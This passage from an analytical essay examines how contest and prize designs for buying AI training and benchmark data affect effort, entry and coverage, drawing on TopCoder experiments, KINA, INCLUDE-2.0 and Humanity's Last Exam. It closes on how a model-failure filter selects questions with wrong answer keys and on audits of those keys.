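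| 0.8 | 0.341 | 0.218 |
| 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.833 |

When the field grows, the weakest entrants reduce their effort only slightly, because they had little chance of winning and were making little effort to begin with. Those in the upper middle cut back the most in absolute terms, because they had a real chance and now have more close rivals. Only entrants with ability above about 0.93 work harder. They are still favourites to win, but a larger field is more likely to include someone nearly as good, so they must do more to stay ahead.

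Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes, held between 2005 and 2007, in which TopCoder had assigned 2,775 programmers to rooms at random. When a room had 19 people instead of 17, the scores of the least skilled barely changed, those of people with middling skill fell, and those of the most skilled, roughly the top 5 per cent, rose.

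The researchers then fitted Moldovanu and Sela's model to the data and used it to simulate rooms of other sizes. Increasing the number of entrants from 14 to 25 with the same prizes lowered the average score by 41 points and raised the maximum by 386. The second figure is somewhat uncertain because it comes from a model, extends beyond the largest room in the data, and is far more favourable to large contests than Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani's direct comparison of rooms, which found no reliable change in the best score. The studies also used different measures, with total scores over three problems in one and scores on single problems in the other.

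A buyer who wants to keep people of middling skill interested can separate them from the strongest. In Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti's simulations, dividing one large field into four by skill raised scores near the top of each new division, where people had a better chance of a prize. The best people in the bottom division gained up to 268 points. Scores fell near the bottom of each division, because the people there no longer had weaker rivals close behind them. For the chemistry contest, the buyer could run separate competitions for doctoral students and professors.

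### Admitting only the ablest

A buyer who can identify the most able experts in advance could admit only them. Liu and colleagues studied a contest in which the buyer ranks everyone who registers, admits the top few, and announces the ability of the best person who missed out. Everyone admitted then knows that all their rivals are above that level.

If costs are linear, the whole prize should go to the winner, as in a contest without a shortlist. If the buyer wants the best possible entry and the pool of registrants is large, the ideal shortlist has two people. As the pool grows, the expected quality of the best entry approaches m/(2m − 1) times the highest possible ability, where m is the number admitted and the prize is 1. This multiple is 0.67 for a shortlist of two, 0.60 for three and 0.53 for ten, compared with 0.50 without a shortlist, so admitting only two people raises the expected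 quality of the best entry by a third. The gain is smaller in small pools. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shortlist of two raises the expected quality from 0.48 to 0.61 with twenty registrants, but only from 0.33 to 0.35 with three.

Total effort equals the expected ability of the second-ablest registrant, whatever the size of the shortlist. With three registrants and evenly spread abilities, that is 1/2, the same as in the earlier example of a single prize. People on a shorter list face stronger rivals and work harder, which exactly offsets the lost effort of the people turned away. The best entry improves with a shorter list because the same total effort goes into fewer entries.

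This exact balance depends on linear costs. If costs are convex, two chemists are unlikely to do the work of twenty for the same prize. A shortlist of two is also not always best, since Liu and colleagues give an example with a limited pool in which the buyer should admit more.

The most demanding assumption is that the buyer can measure ability before anyone submits work. Liu and colleagues tested this by using a measure that combined each person's true ability, weighted at 60 per cent, with random noise. A shortlist of two still produced a better top entry than an open contest for all three distributions of ability they tried. TopCoder and Kaggle could supply ratings from past contests that are at least that informative. But a laboratory recruiting physicians who have never written a question for an AI model can judge them only by their qualifications, and a good clinician may be a poor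 question writer.

In this model, luck also plays no part in the quality of an entry, so the buyer loses nothing by having fewer attempts. This assumption is least realistic for unpredictable problems. At TopCoder, the chance that the highest-rated person in a room would win fell by an estimated 7 per cent with each additional area of knowledge a problem involved, although the estimate was not statistically significant. Ratings may therefore be least reliable on the problems where extra attempts help most. Shortlisting makes more sense when past performance is a good guide, or when the buyer cannot afford to judge hundreds of entries, many of them now written with AI.

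### Experts who could earn a wage instead

The number of people a buyer is willing to admit may not matter if few want to enter. Each hour spent on a contest costs an expert $90 if she could earn that much elsewhere. If effort in the share-of-effort model includes the value of her time, her expected profit, V/n², is what she gains beyond her wage. With a $10,000 prize, that is $100 when there are ten entrants and $1 when there are a hundred. If she also needs an hour to read the rules, entering is worthwhile only when V/n² is at least $90, so the prize will attract no more than ten entrants, however many people are eligible.

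Terwiesch and Xu also considered experts who differ in ability and know their own. Only those above a certain level enter, and the least able of them expects to win only if every other eligible expert is weaker. With 100 eligible experts, a $10,000 prize and a $90 cost of entry, someone better than a fraction p of the field should enter if 10,000p⁹⁹ is at least 90, which requires p to be at least about 0.95. Only about the five most able experts would enter, so the cost of entry selects them without the buyer having to measure anyone's ability.

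However, this assumes that everyone gives up the same amount by entering. The ablest chemists probably have the best-paid alternatives. If the strongest could earn $170 an hour elsewhere and the weakest $40, a contest might mainly attract the weaker ones, because they give up less by entering. Terwiesch and Xu advise a buyer who wants only the best entry to charge no entry fee when success depends on trial and error or on the buyer's taste. They suggest that the buyer may even benefit from covering part of the cost of entering.

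Some people also like to compete. Boudreau and Lakhani (2012), in *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers*, measured how much this matters in an experiment with NASA and TopCoder. Over ten days, 1,040 programmers worked on an algorithm for choosing the contents of the medical kit for space missions. They worked in rooms of twenty, competing either as individuals or in four teams of five.

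The researchers ranked everyone by skill and paired neighbours in the ranking. They randomly chose one member of each pair, asked whether that person would rather compete alone or join a team, and generally followed the preference. They put the other member in the same kind of room without asking. This produced two equally skilled groups, one whose members worked the way they preferred and one with an ordinary mix of preferences. About half of those asked clearly preferred to compete alone, and 35 per cent preferred a team.

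| Average hours worked | People placed by preference | People placed without being asked |
|---|---|---|
| Competing alone | 14.92 | 6.60 |
| Working in a team | 11.57 | 8.97 |

People who had chosen to compete alone worked more than twice as long as equally skilled people who were assigned to do so without being asked their preference. About half of the second group would probably have chosen competition too, which suggests that those who disliked it did very little. The effect of choice was nearly as large as the effect of money. Boudreau and Lakhani offered some randomly chosen rooms an additional $1,000 to share among the top five people or within the winning team. In rooms where people competed alone, this added about nine hours per person, or around 180 hours for twenty people, which is about one hour for every $5.50 of prize money.

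That is a tiny fraction of an expert's usual rate, but it is a poor basis for a budget. Everyone in the experiment had already volunteered for a contest platform, and all were competing for an overall prize of $1,000 and a place at a space shuttle launch. Nobody had the option of a guaranteed wage for the same work. Participants also reported their own hours, which don't measure the quality of their work.

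The experiment is more useful as a warning about who enters. An open contest attracts people who chose to compete, so their effort is a poor guide to how a data company's hourly contractors would respond to being paid by rank. Many of those contractors may have taken the job for its steady pay, and they would resemble the participants who were not asked whether they wanted to compete.

### Recognition, careers and authorship

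Only about a third of TopCoder's algorithm contests in the 2011 study offered cash, and TopCoder executives told Boudreau and colleagues that performance was much the same with or without it. Members care about their public ratings, which companies such as Google and Microsoft have used in hiring, and the strongest take it personally when they do not come first. In the later study, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti found signs of these motives in the scores. They estimated that competitors valued finishing fifth or tenth, although only the top two received money, and that people would score about 138 points with no prize at stake.

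Contests for AI data can similarly offer co-authorship. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, offered it to people whose questions they accepted, in addition to cash prizes. Authorship offered this way works like a bounty, so it can keep people interested even when the field is so large that each entrant expects to gain little from the prize. If a chemist values authorship at $500 and has a reasonable chance of acceptance, it matters far more to her than the $1 of expected profit from competing with 99 others for $10,000.

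Offering authorship instead of cash also affects who enters. A doctoral student or young academic may value a publication highly, while a nurse, an electrician or a partner in a law firm may have no use for one. A buyer who makes this substitution is likely to hear mostly from universities, even if the aim is to collect material from many occupations.

### Letting one person reserve a task

In all these contests, the buyer pays for the same work many times. In the share-of-effort model, ten entrants do $9,000 worth of work for a $10,000 prize, but the winning entry contains only $900 worth. This is wasteful if the buyer has no use for the other nine entries. If the buyer had assigned ten different tasks to ten different people, the same budget might have produced ten usable results.

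Prime Intellect buys task environments in roughly this way. It runs an online hub where anyone can share environments, and it has published a list of the ones it wants, many with bounties. When the hub opened, Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) invited contributors to "claim a lock" on a task by submitting a first draft or a design document. The lock holder can spend a week on the task without worrying that someone else will finish first.

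Two months later, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) divided the tasks into two groups. Anyone can attempt the smaller ones, which pay $100 to $500. The larger ones pay from $1,000 to more than $5,000, and the company assigns each to an applicant it has approved. It pays only on successful completion, which for a new version of an established benchmark means reproducing the known scores of a relevant set of models. By then, bounties and a residency programme had brought in more than 400 environments, including over 80 reviewed implementations.

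Without a lock that reserves a task for one contributor, people may again duplicate each other's work. Prime Intellect's *ART-E / ART* offers $200 to $800 for an environment based on an email-searching agent and is open to everyone. In May 2026, one contributor announced a finished version of the easier part. A week later, before starting work, a second asked whether that version already covered the task. A few days after that, a third offered to try it.

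Reservation also has drawbacks. The buyer sees only one attempt, and someone else might have done better. The person who holds the task has no rival, so she has no financial reason to exceed the standard, and if she stalls, the task waits. The buyer also has to know in advance what to ask for and how to recognise it. Prime Intellect can do both when it wants a copy of an existing benchmark, because published scores show whether the copy works. A second copy would also be worth almost nothing. A laboratory that wants a chemistry question nobody has thought of cannot specify the question in advance, so it cannot list it for someone to reserve.

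## Paying for a varied collection instead of the best entry

A laboratory that cannot list the questions it needs has to hope that its chemists will choose different topics. Most prize rules give them no reason to, because the prize for an entry does not depend on what the other entries cover.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage is how much of the relevant range of skills or situations a collection includes. It describes the whole collection, whereas novelty, which Graff Zivin and Lyons's judges rated, describes a single entry. A collection whose entries vary widely in quality can still have poor coverage, because they may all test the same skill.

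A diverse group of entrants may help, but people from many backgrounds can still write about the same fashionable topic. Their backgrounds matter most when the material is hard for others to reach. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages from exams found with the help of native speakers and regional associations.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, give a formula for coverage. They used it to select the questions for KINA, a test of AI models' knowledge with 899 questions in 261 narrow disciplines. Experts first list the central methods, problems, theorems, concepts and applications of a discipline. Each entry u on the list has a weight, μ(u). A language model scores how well each candidate question q tests u, on a scale from 0 to 1. If that score is s(q, u), the coverage of a set of questions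 S is:

F(S) = Σᵤ μ(u) × [the highest s(q, u) of any question q in S]

For each skill on the list, the formula counts only the score of the question that tests it best. It then takes the weighted sum of these scores.

Suppose a laboratory cares equally about reaction rates and spectroscopy, so each has a weight of 0.5. Three chemists offer one question each:

| Question | Score on reaction rates | Score on spectroscopy | Coverage on its own |
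|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

C is the weakest question on its own, but if the laboratory already has A, adding C raises coverage from 0.50 to 0.75, while adding B raises it only to 0.55. If the laboratory has both A and C, B adds nothing. If the contest scored the questions separately and paid for the best two, the laboratory would get A and B and miss most of spectroscopy.

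Under this formula, a question never becomes more valuable as the collection grows. It raises the score for a skill only by the amount it beats the best question already there, and that best score can only rise. A buyer can therefore choose well by repeatedly taking whichever question adds the most coverage. Jin and colleagues show that the resulting set has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the coverage of the best possible set of the same size. They do not claim this guarantee for their full procedure, which also limits the number of questions per subfield and excludes near-duplicates.

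The formula depends on the quality of the experts' list. Different experts might list different skills, and Jin and colleagues did not check how much they agreed. The formula also gives no credit for a second good question on the same skill. That suits a short test, but a model usually needs many examples to learn a skill. A buyer of training data could instead count the best fifty questions for each skill, so that similar questions would lose value more slowly.

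### Risky entries under steep prizes

Steep prizes encourage entrants to try unproven ideas, but this may not produce variety. In the chemistry contest, where twenty entrants compete for prizes of $30,000, $15,000 and $9,000, suppose each chemist can either write an ordinary set of questions that is certain to score 60 or gamble on an untested kind that has a one-in-four chance of scoring 90 and otherwise scores 20. The gamble's average score is only 37.5.

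If all twenty chemists write ordinary sets and a lottery breaks the tie, each expects to win $2,700. A chemist who gambles while the others write ordinary sets has a 25 per cent chance of the $30,000 first prize, which is worth $7,500 on average. The others have the same incentive, so they gamble too. Once everyone gambles, each again expects $2,700. A chemist who then went back to an ordinary set would expect only about $1,250, because several rivals would probably beat her.

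| Outcome for the laboratory | All write ordinary sets | All gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of the best set | 60 | Almost 90 |
| Average score | 60 | 37.5 |
| Expected number of sets scoring at least 50 | 20 | 5 |

Gambling greatly helps a laboratory that keeps only the best set, but it hurts one that trains on all twenty, because most of the sets are now poor. The second laboratory could discourage gambling by giving equal prizes to everyone except the chemist who comes last. If the others played safe, an ordinary set would then win a prize 95 per cent of the time, and a gamble only 25 per cent of the time.

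Equal prizes do not reward variety, however. Nor do the schedules that Golrezaei and colleagues recommend, because neither of the two main aims they consider depends on whether ten entries cover ten subjects or one.

Risk-taking improves coverage only if entrants take different risks. The example assumes that each gamble succeeds or fails independently. If all twenty chemists bet on the same untested topic, their bets may succeed or fail together, and the laboratory then has only a one-in-four chance of getting an outstanding set. A chemist would then have some reason to choose a different topic, because an ordinary set would come first whenever the shared bet failed. But she would choose that topic because her rivals had not bet on it, and the laboratory might already have data on it.

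### Originality in logo contests

An entrant's willingness to try something new also depends on how close the contest is. *Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2018) studied 122 online contests in which freelance designers competed to design a logo for a client. The average contest lasted eight days, attracted 96 designs from 33 people and paid $250 to a single winner. Clients could rate designs from one to five stars during the contest. Designers saw their own ratings and the distribution of their rivals' ratings, but not the rating of any particular rival design.

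In Gross's model, a designer who has submitted one logo can stop, submit a variation on it, or try a new idea. Her chance of winning is her share of the combined quality of all the designs. For example, let her first logo have a quality of 1. A variation adds another design of quality 1. A new idea adds one of quality 4 with a probability of 40 per cent, and otherwise one of quality 0.25. Her chance of winning then depends on the combined quality of her rivals' designs:

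| Rivals' combined quality | Chance if she stops | Chance with a variation | Chance with a new idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80.0% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 28.6% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Suppose either kind of second design takes $10 worth of her time. In the first case she should submit a variation, because she is well ahead and has little to gain from a much better logo. In the second she should submit a new idea, because she is behind and needs a much better logo. In the third she should stop, because the competition is so strong that even the new idea adds only about $4 to her expected winnings.

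Gross tested these predictions with software that scores the similarity of two images from 0 to 1. A designer who had just received her first five-star rating typically followed it with a near copy. The similarity of her new design to her best earlier work rose by 0.9 relative to designers with low ratings. The effect was roughly half as large if a rival also had a five-star design.

Top-rated designers were most likely to submit original work when they faced exactly one competitor of similar quality, with roughly even odds of winning. Additional competitors of that quality did not make the designs more original, and they made designers more likely to give up.

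Clients gave ratings at unpredictable times, so Gross could compare designers who knew about a strong rival with designers who did not know yet. He also found no link between designers' choices and ratings that arrived later, which makes it less likely that a hidden difference between contests explains the results. To test whether originality was risky, he asked professional designers to rate the five-star logos again on a longer scale. They gave original designs higher ratings on average but disagreed about them more.

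These results concern variety within one person's work, because Gross compared each new design with the same designer's earlier ones. When he compared people's first designs with everything already in the contest, he found little effect of competition, so the study does not show that close competition improves coverage across entrants. It is still relevant to a contest that asks each chemist for ten questions. If the buyer gives feedback after each one, a chemist whose first question scores well may write nine variations on it, especially if she believes that nobody else is close.

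### Showing entrants each other's work

If entrants can see what others have submitted, they can avoid repeating it, but they can also copy whatever is doing well. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested the effect of sharing work in another TopCoder experiment. In it, 733 members had two weeks to write an algorithm for Harvard Medical School that would annotate genetic sequences quickly and accurately. They could submit as often as they liked, and software scored each submission.

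The researchers randomly divided the members into three groups of about 244 with similar skill ratings. In the first, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended, although everyone could see the scores. In the second, the whole group could see and reuse each submission immediately. The third followed the first rule for one week and the second rule for the next. Three experts with doctorates identified ten techniques in the code, and the researchers counted each distinct combination of techniques as one approach.

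| Outcome | Code hidden until the end | Code visible at once |
|---|---|---|
| People who submitted something | 46 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 99 |
| Average hours of work reported | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Distinct approaches in the group | 27 | 19 |
| Distinct approaches per participant | 1.96 | 1.67 |
| Best final score | 71 | 100 |
| Final score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 11 |

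People participated less, worked less and collectively tried fewer approaches when others could use their code straight away, but the best solutions were much better. Of the 33 people who submitted something under this arrangement, 30 looked at other people's code, examining an average of 34 submissions each. They could build on the strongest solution so far without having to discover it themselves.

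The group with visible code produced more approaches per submission, at 0.19 compared with 0.08. This difference does not show that sharing made people more inventive, because new approaches usually become rarer as submissions accumulate. A group with 319 submissions would probably have a lower ratio than one with 99 even if people behaved the same way.

The researchers formed only one group for each rule, so a single excellent programmer could have made a large difference, particularly where everyone could copy that person's code. The prizes also differed. The top five solutions received the whole $1,000 a week when code was hidden, but only half when it was visible, with the other half going to people whose earlier work the winners said they had used. Smaller prizes for finishing first may therefore explain part of the drop in effort. Boudreau and Lakhani report that the third group's results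 support the main comparison. They caution that sharing might not produce better solutions to other problems, but they think the trade-off between effort and reuse applies more generally.

The Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises experiments on innovation policy, concludes that sharing unfinished work is probably more useful when an effective solution already exists, and that waiting until the end to share could work better when none does. A buyer looking for one winning recipe for a training dataset might therefore let entrants build on a strong early recipe, but imitation is more harmful when the buyer wants hundreds of different questions.

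Such a buyer could publish how many questions it has received on each topic but keep the questions hidden. Entrants would know where the gaps were without having a successful question to copy. Boudreau and Lakhani acknowledged that more information could lead people to explore new ground, though they predicted that people would usually converge on what already worked. Pay is likely to affect which of the two people do. A chemist who learns that there are few questions on spectroscopy has no financial reason to write one if a question on reaction rates is easier to write and pays the same.

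### A separate pot for each field

Suppose a laboratory pays $100 for every question that current AI models get wrong. Entrants have time for 100 attempts between them, and each can write in either of two fields. Models fail on 30 per cent of the attempts in field A and 10 per cent of those in field B. An attempt therefore earns an average of $30 in A and $10 in B, so everyone writes in A. The laboratory pays about $3,000 for 30 questions in A and gets none in B.

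The laboratory could instead set aside $1,500 for each field and divide it equally among the accepted questions in that field. If entrants make *a* attempts in field A, each attempt earns $1,500/*a* on average. The failure rate does not affect this average, because a lower rate means that fewer accepted questions share the money. The same is true in field B. Entrants move between the fields until an attempt earns the same average amount in both, which happens when each field gets 50 attempts.

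| Payment | Attempts in A | Attempts in B | Accepted in A | Accepted in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 per accepted question | 100 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| $1,500 for each field | 50 | 50 | 15 | 5 |
| $750 for A and $2,250 for B | 25 | 75 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

With equal pots, the laboratory gets 15 questions in A and 5 in B for the same $3,000, ten fewer in total than if it spent everything on A. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the laboratory values its first five questions in B compared with its sixteenth to thirtieth in A. If it wants the same number from each field, B needs three times as much money as A, and the total falls to 15.

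The laboratory could also try to correct the imbalance by paying more per question in B. But at $290 everyone would still write in A, and at $310 everyone would write in B. To make the two equally attractive, the laboratory would have to pay exactly $300, which it could work out only if it knew both failure rates in advance. Fixed pots adjust automatically, because the payment per question falls as a field receives more questions. Real experts would respond less abruptly to prices, because a lawyer cannot start writing chemistry questions when the pay improves.

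With fixed pots, the laboratory can overpay in fields with few entrants. If field B receives only one acceptable question, its author collects the whole $1,500, even if the question is ordinary. The laboratory could avoid this by capping the payment per question and keeping the remainder for a later round.

KINA's organisers raised pay in niche disciplines and set a minimum and maximum number of questions for each subfield, but the finished test is still uneven across broad disciplines. Engineering has 34 per cent of the questions, while history and philosophy have 13 questions each. Jin and colleagues attribute engineering's large share to its many subfields, so each discipline's share depends partly on how finely the organisers divided it. A contest with one prize per subfield would favour engineering for the same reason.

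### Duplicate checks and diversity bonuses

Even with a separate pot for chemistry, all the chemists could write about the same reaction. The simplest safeguard is to reject entries that are too similar to earlier ones. For KINA, software represents each question as a list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity between lists, which is close to 1 when two texts are very similar. KINA accepts a question only if its similarity to every question already in the pool is below 0.8.

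A check like this can catch a reworded copy but miss a repeated idea, because two questions may require the same calculation while describing different compounds in different words. Jin and colleagues therefore also had a language model record each question's method, underlying principle, type of answer and main constraints, and used these records to find more near-duplicates. This step depends on the model describing the questions correctly.

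Duplicate checks also create a new risk of wasted work for entrants. A chemist may spend three hours on a question and then discover that someone submitted a similar one the day before. This risk gives her a reason to avoid popular topics, but it may also deter her from entering. KINA reduces it by approving topics before experts write the questions. But a duplicate check only removes entries and gives nobody a reason to fill gaps in the collection.

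A diversity bonus rewards breadth directly. Romanou and colleagues offered one to the people who collected exam questions for INCLUDE-2.0, who could choose between money and co-authorship. The project used flat payment per item and not a contest, but a contest could include a similar bonus. Its rates rose with the number of questions:

| Questions delivered | Basic rate per question |
|---|---|
| 300–500 | $0.50 |
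| 501–800 | $0.60 |
| 801–1,200 | $0.65 |
| 1,201–2,000 | $0.70 |
| Above 2,000 | $50 for each additional 1,000 |

The project paid another $0.05 per question for exams that needed manual processing. It then added 5 per cent to the total if the questions came from one or two subject areas, and 10 per cent if they came from three or more.

At 500 questions, the scheme rewarded volume far more than breadth. Someone who delivered 500 questions that needed no manual processing earned $262.50 if they covered one subject and $275 if they covered three, a difference of $12.50. A 501st question in the same subject would have added about $53 to the one-subject total, because it raised the rate for every question from $0.50 to $0.60.

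The bonus also depended only on how many subjects a person covered, not on which ones the collection lacked. The finished collection has 28,000 questions on language and linguistics, 133 on geography and 47 on journalism and media, but a contributor earned the same bonus for adding any of them as a third subject. The payment formula sets no minimum number of questions per subject, so a single question might be enough to qualify. The bonus gave contributors little reason to correct the imbalance, but the pay scheme is unlikely to be the main reason for it, since they could collect only exams that existed and some of the data was already public.

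The steep drop in pay after 2,000 questions may have done more to increase variety. Each further question earned only $0.05, so one person with access to a huge archive had little reason to keep submitting them, and more of the budget remained for other people and languages.

### Paying for what each entry adds

The most direct remedy is to pay each entrant for the amount by which her entry increases coverage. KINA uses its formula to choose questions and not to pay their authors, but the same calculation could set their pay. At $100 for each unit of coverage, the three chemistry questions from the earlier example would earn $75 between them, since together they have a coverage of 0.75. How they divide it depends on the order in which they arrive:

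| Payment rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per question | $25.00 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| Added coverage, if they arrive in the order A, B, C | $50.00 | $5.00 | $20.00 |
| Added coverage, if they arrive in the order B, A, C | $5.00 | $50.00 | $20.00 |
| Average over all six possible orders | $25.83 | $23.33 | $25.83 |

Submissions A and B are similar and equally good, but whichever arrives first earns ten times as much. This encourages people to submit quickly, perhaps before checking their answers properly. It also makes pay hard to predict, because a chemist working on her submission does not know what others will submit. She could lose most of her expected payment to someone who finished an hour earlier.

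The buyer can remove the advantage of arriving first by waiting until the deadline and paying for each question according to its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all possible orders of arrival (last row of the table). In the example, however, the resulting payments are close to equal. B earns nearly as much as C, although rejecting B would lose the laboratory no coverage and rejecting C would lose it 0.20. The incentive to write about spectroscopy is therefore weak. The buyer also has to calculate contributions to many combinations of entries, which takes much more computation as the contest grows. A random sample of the possible orders can give a good estimate.

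Averaging can also reward copying. If only A and C enter, their Shapley values are $45 and $30. If A's author submits a second, identical copy under another name, each copy earns $23.33, so her total rises to $46.67 although the collection is no better. If somebody else submits the copy, her pay drops from $45 to $23.33. A buyer who pays this way would need to remove duplicates first and decide how much two questions must differ before each deserves payment.

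## Prizes for questions that AI models get wrong

Buyers of test questions usually want them to be hard as well as varied. One way to get hard questions is a model filter, which accepts only questions that current AI models get wrong. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, used one for Humanity's Last Exam, a test they launched in September 2024 because leading models were close to full marks on established tests. The filter kept out easy questions, but it also let in questions whose recorded answers were wrong, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked as failing it.

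### Prizes and co-authorship

Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper about the test, and those with more accepted questions would be listed earlier. Questions had to be original and hard for non-experts, with answers that other experts in the field would accept. Entrants had until 1 November to submit questions, which the organisers judged themselves.

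Co-authorship worked like a bounty, but the order of authors also rewarded people for contributing more questions. The Brighter Side of News' *Humanity's last exam, the test that modern AI still struggles to pass* reports that one author contributed 73 of the public questions, the second most of anyone. Contributing many questions did not necessarily bring much money. hynwprk's page *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 14 accepted questions and a total prize of $500, or about $36 per question.

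The judges could consider how novel a question was compared with other entries, so the prizes gave entrants some reason to avoid crowded topics. But the call set aside no money for particular fields, and the finished test covers them unevenly. Mathematics accounts for 41 per cent of the questions, chemistry for 7 per cent and engineering for 4 per cent. The organisers say they emphasised mathematics, so some of this imbalance was deliberate.

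### How entrants got past the filter

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that entrants typed a question and its answer into a web page, which ran the question through GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without images also went through two other versions of o1. If a question had an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model answered correctly, because that model might have guessed.

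Entrants found it difficult to write questions that every model got wrong. In *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025), an economist recalls writing questions that several models got wrong but at least one got right, which made them useless for the contest. A research group at VUB, a university in Brussels, also contributed questions and said it was becoming nearly impossible to find questions that AI could not answer.

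The filter changed what people wrote about. The mathematician cesaregardito says in *Humanity's last exam* that the prizes and co-authorship attracted him. He began with undergraduate group theory and moved on to topics from his master's degree, but o1 solved most of the questions that the simpler models had got wrong. He finally had some success with modular representation theory, the small field of his doctorate. He did not think this material was harder than his master's topics, only less common, and he suspected that the models had seen less of it in training. Another entrant, sweenesm (2025), chose an area of materials science where researchers had published false ideas and later corrected them, hoping that the models would repeat the mistakes. The organisers did not accept that question, and sweenesm does not know why.

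Human judges blocked some of the easier ways to beat the models. The economist and their young son found that every model failed to calculate certain hyperfactorials, which are products such as 1¹ × 2² × 3³. The judges rejected the question as too simple, in line with a rule against trick questions and plain calculation.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to beat the models. Dividing the $500,000 by the number of questions at each stage gives a rough price:

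| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Prize money per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 70,000 | – | $7 |
| Questions that beat the models and went to reviewers | 13,000 | 19% | $38 |
| Candidates after expert review | 6,000 | 46% | $83 |
| Questions in the public test | 2,500 | 42% | $200 |

An entrant could reword a question and try again, so not every attempt was a new question. The $200 figure is slightly too high as a price per accepted question, because the organisers kept some accepted questions private to detect models that had memorised the public ones. Even $200 is less than the $270 that a chemist would earn for three hours' work at $90 an hour, and there were an average of 28 attempts for each public question. If an attempt took half an hour, the prizes paid about $14 an hour. Many entrants must have valued co-authorship or enjoyed the challenge.

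The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose questions in their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions for the test. Neither round required anyone to solve the question. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' first paper on the test, states that reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

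The five-minute limit saved a great deal of labour. Spending five minutes on each of the 13,000 questions would take about 1,080 hours and cost $97,500 at $90 an hour. Spending an hour on each would cost $1.17 million, more than twice the prize money. The organisers relied partly on the public to find the remaining errors, inviting readers to report mistakes after the test was released. They also removed questions that a web search could easily answer. The test originally had 3,000 questions, according to Queen Mary University of London, which had two of the prize winners on its staff. The public version now has 2,500.

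### Why a model filter selects wrong answer keys

An answer key is the answer recorded as correct for a question. Suppose a chemist makes an arithmetic slip and records 14 when the true answer is 12. A model that answers 12 appears to be wrong, as does one that answers 9, so the question passes the filter unless a model makes the same slip as the chemist. A sound question, however, passes only if it is too hard for the models.

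Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answer keys. The models miss all 50, along with 15 per cent of the 950 sound questions, or about 142. Roughly 192 questions pass, and 26 per cent of them have wrong keys, compared with 5 per cent of all submissions. If reviewers then catch half the wrong keys, 25 remain among about 167 questions, or 15 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how good the models are:

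| Sound questions the models miss | Sound questions that pass, out of 950 | Share of wrong keys before review | Share after reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 10% | 5% |
| 15% | 142 | 26% | 15% |
| 5% | 47 | 51% | 34% |
| 1% | 9 | 84% | 72% |

If a share k of submissions have wrong answer keys and the models miss a share m of the questions with correct keys, the share of wrong keys among the questions that pass is k/(k + (1 − k)m). This share rises as m falls, and reaches 100 per cent when m is zero. A buyer who keeps the same rule therefore gets worse data as models improve.

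The denominator is the share of all submissions that pass. For Humanity's Last Exam, about 19 per cent of attempts passed, almost the same as in the example with 15 per cent. At that rate, each percentage point of wrong answer keys among attempts becomes more than five points among the questions sent to reviewers.

Some assumptions in this calculation are too simple. Models sometimes share an expert's misconception, particularly if it is common in their training texts, and the filter then rejects the question. If the models matched a fifth of the wrong keys, the 26 per cent in the example would fall to 22 per cent. Experts also respond to better models by choosing harder topics. This may maintain the share of sound questions that the models miss, but experts probably make more mistakes on harder topics too. If the models still missed 15 per cent of sound questions but 10 per cent of submissions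 had wrong keys, 43 per cent of the questions that passed the filter would be wrong.

An entrant who keeps submitting questions until one passes the filter needs about five attempts when models miss 15 per cent of sound questions, and about ten when they miss 5 per cent. Each extra attempt gives even an honest entrant another chance to make a mistake that passes the filter.

If several models independently answer 12, the chemist does have good reason to check her 14. In three cases, cesaregardito found that a model's answer was better than his own. But an entrant who finds a mistake in her own answer loses a question that was about to qualify for a prize, so the payment rule discourages her from checking.

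### Audits of the answer keys

Three groups have checked the keys, and their results differ widely.

Before the release, the organisers recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the author and the students discussed it until they agreed. In the first audit, the organisers found several kinds of unreliable question, including those that were open-ended, relied on rounded numbers, or came from authors whose questions reviewers seldom accepted. They removed or revised similar questions and then audited a second sample. They estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4 per cent of the answer keys in the public test.

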